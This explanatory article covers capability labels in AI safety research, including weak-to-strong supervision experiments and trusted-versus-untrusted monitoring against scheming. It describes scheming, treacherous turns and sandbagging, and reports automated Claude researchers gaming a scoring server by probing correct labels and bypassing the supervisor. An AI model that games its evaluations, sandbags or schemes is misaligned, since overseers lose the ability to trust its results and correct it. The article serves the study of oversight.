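# Relative and absolute capability labels in AI safety: trusted and untrusted models, weak and strong supervisors

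## What relative and absolute capability labels say

A capability label is a word or phrase that describes how able an AI model is, such as "weak", "strong", "human-level" or "superhuman". These labels are common in AI safety research because much of it concerns how a person or a model can check another model's work. A relative label describes a model's ability compared with that of whoever checks it. An absolute label describes the model's ability against a standard unrelated to the checking, usually how well people do the same task. A model can have both kinds of label at once, and one can change without the other.

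OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 2023), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 learned from answers supplied by a much smaller language model. It calls the small model the weak supervisor and GPT-4 the strong model. These labels compare the models with each other, but both models can also be described as less capable than a human expert. The summary gives no human scores, but it explains that OpenAI could not yet directly study people supervising an AI smarter than themselves, and it offers the two models as a stand-in. That only makes sense if both were, broadly speaking, below human ability at the time.

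Relative and absolute capability labels can't be inferred from each other. If a weak model supervises a strong one, both could be beginners or both could be highly capable. A reader who knows only that both models fall short of an expert can't tell which one supervises the other.

The evaluator is the person or model that supervises, judges or monitors, and the evaluated model is the model whose outputs or actions the evaluator checks. In OpenAI's pair, the small model is the evaluator and GPT-4 is the evaluated model. A relative label, such as "weak supervisor" or "strong student", compares the capabilities of the two. An absolute label, such as "human-level" or "expert-level", compares capability with a standard outside the pair, usually human performance. It is absolute only in the sense that the standard stays the same if the evaluator is replaced.

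A relative label describes a model's place in a pair, so the same model can have different labels in different texts. GPT-4 is the strong model in OpenAI's announcement, but it is the dumb model in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023), a short post that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published some weeks earlier. In that post, GPT-4 monitors a hypothetical successor. GPT-4 was equally capable in both cases, but it was paired with a different model. Relative labels apply to people in the same way. OpenAI calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models, and that would include the best surgeon or programmer alive.

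### What counts as a capability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently they can perform them, in specific conditions. The term has to cover both people and AI systems for a model to be called human-level. The conditions matter too, because a model with a web browser and an hour to work can probably do things that the same model cannot do in a single short reply.

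*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a stricter definition from philosophy, by Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Under this definition a test score is only evidence of a capability, because it records what the model did on that test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes performance, the value observed on a test, from capability, the underlying property that explains that value. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. That figure depends on the problems as much as on the model, and it does little to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

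Calling one model weaker than another because it scored lower is an inference. It is usually reliable, but less so if the lower-scoring model might have a reason to do badly.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do with its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The labels "strong" and "expert-level" don't indicate whether a system has this propensity.

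### Evaluators, people and other models on the market

Authors commonly compare a model to its evaluator, to human performance, or to the other models that exist at the time. It is easy to switch from one comparison to another without noticing.

Comparing a model with an evaluator takes the least work, since it needs only two models and one test. It assumes that the two models can be ranked in a single order, which is true on a given task but need not be true in general. Zhou and colleagues describe a system by a list of separate abilities. In their example, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, and it will probably fail because its second ability is too low. If we add a second model with levels 1, 4, 1 and 2, it should answer that question but fail one that requires a high level of the third ability, so neither model is stronger overall. *Weak-to-Strong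 Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper behind OpenAI's summary, largely avoids this problem by using language models that share a general architecture and a body of training text but differ enormously in training computation. The order of two models from different companies could easily depend on the task.

Most absolute labels compare a model with people. Zhou and colleagues criticise "populational" measurements, which depend on who else took the test. Relative labels are populational in this sense because they depend on the other model in the comparison. On Zhou and colleagues' own scales, a question's level depends on how few people could answer it: roughly one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. A model's ability is the level at which it has an even chance of being right. This fixed standard has the advantage that the result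 does not change when another company releases a better model. However, the proportions are a rule of thumb and were not measured by testing thousands of people. The researchers wrote descriptions of each level with the proportions in mind and had GPT-4o apply the descriptions. Labels that mention people can also refer to very different standards. The same paper's glossary defines "superhuman performance" as exceeding the average human or even the best one.

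The label "frontier" compares a model with others on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "frontier AI" as a term sometimes used for particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also defines it by capability, sets no fixed threshold for size or training computation, and notes that the boundary will move as the technology does. Like an absolute label, "frontier" relies on a standard outside the pair of evaluator and evaluated model, but that standard changes over time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without itself changing.

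*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which finds no agreed definition of frontier AI, sorts existing definitions by their criteria and uses "relative capability" to mean comparison with today's most advanced models. This is separate from whether a model is stronger or weaker than its supervisor, and readers who move between policy documents and research papers will meet both senses.

Burns and colleagues make all three comparisons in one paper. They call GPT-4 "strong" relative to its supervisor. They compare models with humans when they describe the models they ultimately worry about as "superhuman", and when they hope for leaps like the one from a supervisor at a third-grade level to a student at a twelfth-grade level. They also call the small supervisor a "GPT-2-level" model, which compares it with an earlier OpenAI product. According to a footnote, this supervisor is a small relative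 of GPT-4 rather than GPT-2 itself, though someone skimming the paper could easily take "GPT-2-level" for its name.

### An order of ability and a state of evidence

"Weak" and "strong" rank models by capability relative to each other. Papers often apply "trusted" and "untrusted" to the same two models, but these labels describe what people know about a model. A model is trusted if there is good evidence that it is not working against its developers, and untrusted if that evidence is missing. An untrusted model may still be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended.

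Shlegeris's post explains why weak models are so often the trusted ones. The worry is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues other goals. In 2023 he knew of no reliable way to examine a highly capable model and establish that it was not scheming. But developers could test whether a model was able to reason through such a deception, and a model too incompetent to do so was surely not scheming. The models trusted on the basis of this test are therefore the less capable ones. The more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be on these grounds that it is harmless.

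This depends on the available evidence and could change. Shlegeris wrote that his distinction would become obsolete if researchers found another way to show that a model is not scheming. A model could then be both strong and trusted. Even without such a discovery, a weaker and a stronger model can have the same trust label. Both are trusted if they are far too limited to scheme, and both are untrusted if they are capable of scheming.

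The weak supervisor in the OpenAI work also has a different role from Shlegeris's trusted model, and the two have little in common beyond being less capable than the models they evaluate. Burns and colleagues use their small model as a stand-in for a person, to learn about humans supervising superhuman systems. Their immediate fear is that the strong student will copy its supervisor's mistakes, and they do not assume that it is plotting. Shlegeris wants the trusted model to be the actual evaluator, because it is so cheap to run that developers can have it read everything, which they could never ask of a person.

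### Where the human stands

Humans come into Shlegeris's arrangement as a third party. They are trusted, expensive and slow. Suppose an untrusted model is working on a computer and proposes a command to run. The trusted model reads the command and, now and then, passes one up to a person for review. How much good the person can do depends on how her ability compares with that of the two models, and the post singles out two orderings for research:

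- trusted model < untrusted model < human
- trusted model < human < untrusted model

Suppose a skilled programmer solves 50 out of 100 problems. In an early year, the trusted model solves 20 and the untrusted model solves 40. Some years later, a better trusted model solves 40 and a better untrusted model solves 60. The trusted model is weaker by 20 problems both times, so every relative label that was right for the early pair is also right for the later one. The only change in the ranking is that the programmer was above both models and is now between them.

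In the early year, the human reviewer is the best judge available, and she has a fair chance of recognising a harmful command if she sees it. But she can read only a small part of what the untrusted model writes, so catching harmful commands depends mostly on how well the trusted model selects what she reads. More hours of human review would help directly.

In the later year she is still a better judge than the trusted model, so it is still worth asking her. But the untrusted model may now write something whose danger neither she nor the trusted model can see, and giving her more time helps much less with that. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety or even for whether it follows their instructions. The change is probably gradual, because judging work is often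 easier than producing it, and a person may still supervise a somewhat better programmer than herself with reasonable success. Whether she can do so depends on how her ability compares with the untrusted model's, and the gap between the two models has no bearing on it.

In the third possible case, the human is below both models. On the invented test, the trusted model would solve 60 problems and the untrusted model 80, again 20 points apart. Shlegeris sets this case aside, reasoning that one should then probably always use the trusted model instead of the human.

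He guessed that the first two orderings would be hard to tell apart when it mattered most. By the time AI systems are useful enough to make AI companies work ten times faster, he expected untrusted models to be roughly as intelligent as humans and trusted models to be somewhat less so. This situation is almost exactly at the boundary between the two orderings. A developer in that position would know which of its models was stronger but might be unsure whether its own staff could still follow what the stronger one was doing.

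Researchers use relative labels mainly because they can run experiments with them. Burns and colleagues object that earlier work on supervising superhuman models either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the day, where the hard part of the problem does not arise. Their own setup works with any pair of weak and strong models, needs no superhuman system, and avoids the delay of using human participants. However, the results may not carry over to humans supervising superhuman models. Burns and colleagues point out that today's models learned from text in which people perform at human level, and that superhuman ability may be harder to draw out.

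Someone who has only a relative label also can't tell whether either model is dangerous. A 20-point gap could separate two harmless models, a harmless model from one that could do serious damage, or two models that could both do serious damage.

Companies and governments have begun to borrow this vocabulary, and it is unclear how much of its meaning still applies in their policies and laws. The reader of a research paper always knows who or what the evaluator is. A company policy or law usually applies to one model at a time, often before anyone has decided who or what will supervise it, so "strong" has no meaning there until someone specifies what the model is stronger than.

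## How weak supervisors and strong students are defined and tested

Researchers used people as weak supervisors before they used weak models. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. Once they think they have succeeded, the experts check the results.

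In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked out Cotra's proposal in detail and ran a simplified version. The paper is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. No system was broadly better than people in 2022, so they needed an existing situation that resembled the problem. Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also debunked studies and plenty of ill-informed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from the model, without asking a doctor or looking anything up.

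"Non-expert" and "expert" are relative labels in this design. The non-experts only have to lack some skill or knowledge that the model has, and the experts only have to be able to tell whether the non-experts succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. QuALITY tests reading comprehension using stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which is too little time to read the story. In the assisted condition, they could chat freely with a language model. The study measured the percentage of questions answered correctly.

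| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

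People working with the model did clearly better than either the people or the model alone. It is less clear, at least on MMLU, whether the model's ability fell between that of non-experts and experts. With no example questions in the prompt, the model scored the same as the average participant. It scored higher, at 61.9%, when the researchers first showed it five example questions with their answers. It improved further when they also had it reason step by step and kept the best of 20 attempts, but it still did no better than four participants voting together.

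The order also depended on who took part. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task and excluded one from each group's results. Working alone, one of the excluded people scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, higher than any of the model's scores. The researchers thought the two were unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating. Excluding them makes sense, because someone who outperforms the model is not a non-expert relative to it. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions also made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

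The researchers used the tests' answer keys in place of experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question. Nobody could give that feedback to someone supervising a system whose answers no one can check.

### Replacing the people with models

Experiments with human participants are slow, and a researcher can speed them up by replacing the non-experts with a less capable model. If an answer key already replaces the experts, the experiment then consists of two models and a test. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment of this form in 2023 and noted that it resembles sandwiching.

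OpenAI's weak supervisor does less than Bowman and colleagues' participants, who questioned their model, cross-checked its answers and decided when to believe it. The supervisor only labels a set of examples and has no further contact with the student. Sandwiching tests whether people can improve their supervision with the model's help, whereas OpenAI tested what a capable model learns from supervision that stays poor.

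Suppose that the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. The procedure then has five steps.

1. The researchers take a small pretrained model, one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no training on this task. They fine-tune it (train it further) on reviews with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its score on a separate test is the weak performance.
2. The weak supervisor labels reviews that it has not seen before. For most tasks these weak labels are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the review is favourable.
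3. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. It never trains on the correct labels for the task.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on this task.
5. They compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR.

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

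A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

Unlike the strong student, the weak supervisor has been trained on correct labels, so "weak" here does not mean untrained. OpenAI calls the student strong because of what this larger model could do if trained well, so the evidence for its strength is its performance ceiling, not its score before training.

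A student that learned to predict its supervisor's labels perfectly would also reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI hopes that a strong student can still outperform a weak supervisor because it has already learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task the student should do, and labels that are mostly right may be enough for that.

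### The same PGR at different levels

PGR is a ratio of two differences, so it does not show how good any of the models are. Suppose that on one test the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the strong ceiling 80. The PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. On another test the scores are 90, 91.5 and 92, and the PGR is 1.5/2, which is also 0.75.

The student falls 5 points short of its ceiling in the low-scoring case and half a point short in the high-scoring case. If a human expert would score 85 on both tests, all three models are below the expert in the low-scoring case and above the expert in the high-scoring case, but the labels "weak supervisor" and "strong student" are correct in both.

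The two figures also differ in reliability. Test scores vary a little with the choice of questions and randomness in training. A one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 in the low-scoring case and by 0.5 in the high-scoring one. In the high-scoring case, a PGR of 0.75 could easily have been 0.25, or 1.25, which would mean that the student scored above its ceiling. Measuring PGR reliably across a narrow gap therefore requires a very precise test.

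PGR can also fall without the student getting any worse. If a supervisor scores 40, its student scores 50 and the ceiling is 65, the PGR is 0.4. With the same supervisor, a larger student that also scores 50 but has a ceiling of 90 has a PGR of 0.2. A drop in PGR can therefore reflect either more unused ability or lower accuracy, so anyone comparing PGRs also needs the three underlying scores. To measure the gap itself, researchers sometimes use Elo ratings from games between the models.

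### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI ran the procedure on three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The first results below come from plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, with no attempt to keep the student from copying mistakes.

On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and text sentiment, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and far larger students. For the largest students, it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

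OpenAI then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. In the formula for this confidence loss given by EleutherAI, which later repeated the experiment with open models, the student's training target is a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction, with the prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that a review is favourable at 0.4 and the student puts it at 0.8, which rounds to 1. With equal weights, the target is 0.7. The supervisor's label alone would have pushed the student towards "unfavourable", but the new target still supports the student's prediction of "favourable".

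With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. PGR alone doesn't show the level of capability reached, but OpenAI also described the result as close to GPT-3.5-level performance. The confidence loss didn't help when the two models were close in size, and for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

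Chess was harder for the models, which had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. OpenAI got better results on chess by training in stages, with a small model supervising a somewhat larger one, which then supervised the next. This method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on the third kind of task.

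That task was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of several replies a person would prefer. Companies use such models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest to ordinary practice. It was also the one on which students did worst. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student differed little in computation. Training the student first on the conversations without the human ratings added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI reached 30 to 40% by also stopping the training at the best point, but it could find that point only by checking the correct answers, which it calls cheating. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

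The experiments also measured how much the students copied their supervisors. In reward modelling with a wide gap between supervisor and student, accuracy on the task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, even as the student got better at predicting its supervisor's labels. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and its student agrees with it on 80%, they must make the same mistake on at least 10%.

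Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, since a larger model has more capacity to learn whatever its training labels contain, including the errors.

Another OpenAI test supports the idea that weak labels mostly bring out knowledge the model already has. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the answer from a model's internal activations. Trained on correct labels, these classifiers were right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% of the time on a model that had first learned from weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the correct answer easier to find in the model's activations, even where the model did not give that answer itself.

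### Why the experiment needs an answer key

The procedure uses correct answers to train the supervisor and the ceiling and to score all three models. OpenAI had these answers because humans can do the tasks, or because something other than the two models can determine the answer. The experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which a person supervises a superhuman model on work that nobody can check. There would then be no correct labels for training a ceiling or scoring the student, so no one could compute a PGR. The person would still be a weak supervisor, but no one would know how much of the model's ability she had brought out.

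A weak supervisor and a strong student can in principle be at any level of capability, but researchers can test a pair only where they have a reliable source of answers. Such sources exist mostly at or below the level of human experts, so an experiment with relative labels still depends on the models' absolute capability.

An answer key also makes it easy to tune a method to the test. OpenAI admits to checking results against the correct answers many times while developing its methods. As a precaution, it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end of development.

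Burns and colleagues name two disanalogies between their pair of models and a human supervising a superhuman model. One is imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they will have learned from so much human writing. If people train such a model on their own judgments, it may learn to answer as a person would instead of giving better answers that it could produce. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small language models, and they seem to have difficulty learning the small models' errors. The larger students' lower rate of copying may therefore be specific to this kind of supervisor and may not hold when the supervisor is human.

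The other disanalogy, pretraining leakage, is the concern that today's models have already been trained on human-level work. A superhuman model may have no superhuman work to train on, and its abilities may be harder to elicit. GPT-4, for instance, had probably been trained on simple science questions much like those in one of the datasets before its weak supervisor labelled any examples.

OpenAI used images to test the effect of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model. DINO learns from images without labels, so it could not have seen the right answers in pretraining. The PGR was still about 40% to 60%, which is good evidence that leakage does not explain the whole effect. But people are very good at recognising objects in pictures, so the experiment did not involve superhuman knowledge.

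Both disanalogies would make the measured PGR higher than people could expect when supervising a superhuman model. OpenAI suggested checking how much they matter by having third graders supervise its strongest models, which would reintroduce human errors. The design also assumes that the student tries to do well, and a student that underperformed on purpose would spoil the measurement.

### A replication with open models

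OpenAI used its own models, and the reward modelling data were private. EleutherAI repeated the language part of the experiment with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), supervised Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion. The two models come from different companies, so the effect does not require a supervisor and a student from the same family.

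EleutherAI used OpenAI's datasets and a few additions, for a total of 25. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21 of them. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all almost perfect, and EleutherAI left these datasets out of its further results. There was practically no gap to recover, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) would have been a ratio of two tiny numbers. The supervisor was still a sixteenth of the student's size, but "weak" and "strong" did not describe a difference in performance on these tasks.

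EleutherAI also computed PGR from a different score. OpenAI had used accuracy, the share of correct answers, while EleutherAI used the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Two models with the same accuracy can rank the examples differently, so the two groups' PGRs are not directly comparable.

The confidence loss that had worked so well for OpenAI beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets here, but the improvement was too small and uneven to be statistically significant. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. EleutherAI used a guess at GPT-4's size to estimate where its own pair of models would fall on OpenAI's charts, and found that the confidence loss had helped little at that point too. OpenAI saw the large benefits with much wider gaps between supervisor and student.

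Most of the other changes EleutherAI tried were no better. It had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result. It also removed the examples on which a simple classifier strongly disagreed with the supervisor, but neither method helped consistently. The group suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Results varied a good deal between datasets. EleutherAI concluded that a developer can't assume a student has learned the right thing and needs to verify it with something more reliable than the weak supervisor's labels.

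### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a much higher PGR, achieved by AI systems acting as the researchers. Anthropic announced the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

The weak supervisor was again a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better, much like OpenAI's reward modelling. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each copy had its own workspace and a rough starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The copies could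 read one another's findings, and a server returned a PGR for each set of predictions they submitted. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a total cost of about $18,000.

A PGR of 0.97 means that the student did almost as well as a four-billion-parameter model can with correct labels. The student was "strong" only relative to its supervisor, which was the one weaker system in the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which was working on both models, was far more capable than either.

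Part of the figure may also come from repeated testing. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could try many variations and keep whichever scored best. Some trained the same model from many random starting points, picked the run that happened to score best and built the next round on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set, which developers use to tune a method, not to judge the final result.

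Others looked for ways around the task:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the supervisor.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests and read off whether it worked.
- Some worked out the correct labels from the server. They changed the prediction for one example, left all the others alone and watched whether the PGR went up.

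Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and that they do not invalidate the results. The researchers had also chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on than mathematics or coding.

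Results on tasks the agents had not developed their methods for are more informative. The best method from the chat task had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The researchers' own best method had about half that PGR on coding. The second-best method from the chat task had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

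Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with the company's own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the result is not evidence that the method works on the larger model. Converting the gain to a PGR would also require knowing the size of the performance gap.

The announcement and the technical account by Wen and colleagues disagree about which method was tested in the production trial. The announcement says it was the agents' most effective method. The Decoder repeats this in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report whose headline adds that the results vanished in production. Wen and colleagues say it was a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical account is right, the production trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

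Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to how the method works. The method prompts the strong model for its opinion on each example, in several wordings. It then estimates how likely the weak supervisor is to be wrong about examples of that kind and combines this estimate with the strong model's opinion to produce a corrected label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the process repeats. When the researchers made Sonnet's base model choose between replies A and B with a single word, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the preferences because they did not let the model reason before choosing. They also accept a more general explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

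The trial tested one idea once, so the methods may still work at scale. It shows that a PGR is specific to a pair of models and a dataset, and that a method can close nearly the whole gap between two small models without measurably improving a large one. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers work directly on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests measure, such as deception and sycophancy.

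### Why a supervisor's accuracy is not enough

Two equally accurate supervisors can differ in how useful they are. Suppose that both label 80% of film reviews correctly, but one makes its mistakes roughly at random, while the other is wrong about every sarcastic review and right about the rest. A student that can already classify reviews well will find no pattern in the random mistakes and may ignore them. But it can learn to treat sarcasm as sincere from the second supervisor, and the more closely it fits the labels, the better it will learn that rule. OpenAI's early experiments with artificial errors support this, since students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

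*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and finds that the supervisor's calibration, as well as its accuracy, limits the student. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. An overconfident supervisor's probabilities don't indicate which labels are doubtful. The paper also finds that too much training on weak labels does harm, which is consistent with the falling accuracy that OpenAI observed.

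*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the student's pretraining mathematically. In its simplified task, each example is a long list of numbers, and the correct answer depends only on how far the example extends in one direction, v*. The supervisor uses a direction that is somewhat off from v*. The student adjusts its own direction, w, step by step to match the supervisor's answers. The starting value of w represents pretraining, and it is related to the task for a pretrained student and random for an untrained one.

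On tasks that have no simple trend to follow, a student that starts from random weights learns almost nothing from the amount of data allowed, even when the labels are correct. A large model without pretraining therefore ends up worse than its weak supervisor, which shows that size alone does not make a student strong.

If the student starts close enough to the correct direction, the outcome is different. Let D be the distance between w and v*. Yao and colleagues prove that the pull of training towards the correct direction is at least

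μD² − φD

Here μ is how strongly the task itself guides the student, and φ is an upper limit on how far the supervisor's errors push the training off course on average. While D is greater than φ/μ, the expression is positive, and training on the flawed labels is guaranteed to move the student towards the truth on average. Once D falls to φ/μ or below, the supervisor's bias may cancel this movement, so further progress is no longer guaranteed. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

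This expression does not include accuracy, so two supervisors with the same share of correct labels can have different values of φ, depending on whether their errors cancel out or all push the same way. Neither supervisor helps a student that starts too far from the correct direction. In the examples Yao and colleagues worked out, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of that direction, though in simulations the student could start up to about 50 degrees away.

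Real language models are much more complicated than this, so the researchers also ran weak-to-strong training on hundreds of snapshots of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published versions from different stages of pretraining. Students from early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors, but students from later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. Parameter count would not have distinguished the students that failed from those that succeeded, because a model's size does not change during pretraining.

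Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which, under other assumptions, students outperform weak supervisors without pretraining, and they do not claim that pretraining is always necessary. For language models, though, their results mean that a supervisor that worked for one student may not work for the next, so a developer who changes either model has to run the comparison again.

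## What makes a model trusted or untrusted

Researchers can call a model weak after comparing its score with another model's, but to call a model trusted they need evidence that it is not scheming. In 2023, the only reliable kind Shlegeris knew of was evidence that the model is unable to scheme. He credits the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research.

A model can only scheme if it can work out that it should hide its goals and when it could safely stop hiding them. A test that finds this ability doesn't show whether the model is a schemer, because an aligned model with the same ability would get the same score.

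Shlegeris thought it less than 50% likely that deceptive alignment would become a notable problem before AI made human work obsolete, but still likely enough to plan for.

### Testing whether a model could scheme

Shlegeris suggested a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions would be about strategy for a treacherous turn, the point at which a scheming model stops behaving well because it expects to get away with it. Others would test situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as what share of the model's code a person reads before running it. A schemer would need to know such facts to judge when it could act unnoticed.

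The developer fine-tunes the model on some of the questions and their correct answers, then scores it on questions it has not seen. The fine-tuning guards against sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Shlegeris expected sandbagging to be very hard here because the developer has the correct answers and can train the model to give them.

A developer can trust a model that scores low on these questions, but needs other evidence before trusting one that scores high. Shlegeris did not settle which questions to use or where to put the cut-off. From his conversations with GPT-4, he suspected that it would do fairly poorly. He also proposed measuring how well models coordinate with each other or with copies of themselves, since many plans for a treacherous turn depend on such coordination.

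The strategy questions are the weaker part of the quiz. A developer can find out how much code people read, but the best way to carry out a treacherous turn is a matter of opinion, so the quiz writers have to supply their own answer. A model could in principle fail these questions and still find a strategy the writers had missed.

OpenAI published a similar test in 2024 in the system card for GPT-4o, the document in which it describes the model and its safety tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, gave GPT-4o 14 tasks on what it knew about itself and how well it understood others. The model reasoned well about other people's beliefs when it answered questions, but did much worse when it had to apply such reasoning as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which the question-answering results alone would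 have supported less well.

### Why "trusted" is not a relative label

"Trusted" is an absolute label when it is based on a test of incapability, because the test's cut-off is the same whichever model the trusted one checks. The label sounds relative because papers use it for one member of a pair.

Suppose a developer trusts any model that scores below 40 out of 100 on the quiz. Model A scores 30 and checks model B, which scores 70. If the developer replaces B with a model that scores 95, A is still trusted. If the replacement scores 35, both models are trusted, and there is little reason to have one check the other for scheming. Now suppose the developer keeps B and trains A further, until A scores 45. A is still 25 points weaker than B, but it is no longer trusted.

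A can lose the label without changing, because the label describes the evidence about A. Someone might find a way of prompting A that raises its score from 30 to 45, which would show that the first score was too low. The developer might also decide after an incident that the cut-off of 40 was too high and lower it to 25.

"Trusted" is closer to "human-level" than to "weak", because it measures a model against an outside standard rather than against the other model in the pair. That standard is how capable a model must be to scheme, though nobody knows exactly how capable that is.

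### Trusted, aligned, trustworthy and competent

When a reader asked whether "trusted" meant "aligned", Shlegeris replied that he meant being sure that a model was not egregiously unaligned and working against its developers. A capable model can therefore be aligned but untrusted, because its developers may not be sure of this. He added that there shouldn't be any models that are trusted but unaligned. That is true as long as the evidence is good, but a developer can still trust an unaligned model by mistake.

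He used "unaligned" narrowly, to mean trying to defeat safety measures in order to gain power, so a trusted model may still flatter its users or invent facts.

A trusted model may also be bad at its job. Suppose it approves a command that sends secret data to an outside server. It may have lacked the competence to understand the command, or it may have understood the command and approved it anyway, which would make it untrustworthy. A low score on the quiz is evidence against untrustworthiness, but it probably makes incompetence more likely, since a model that can't reason about deception may also struggle to recognise it.

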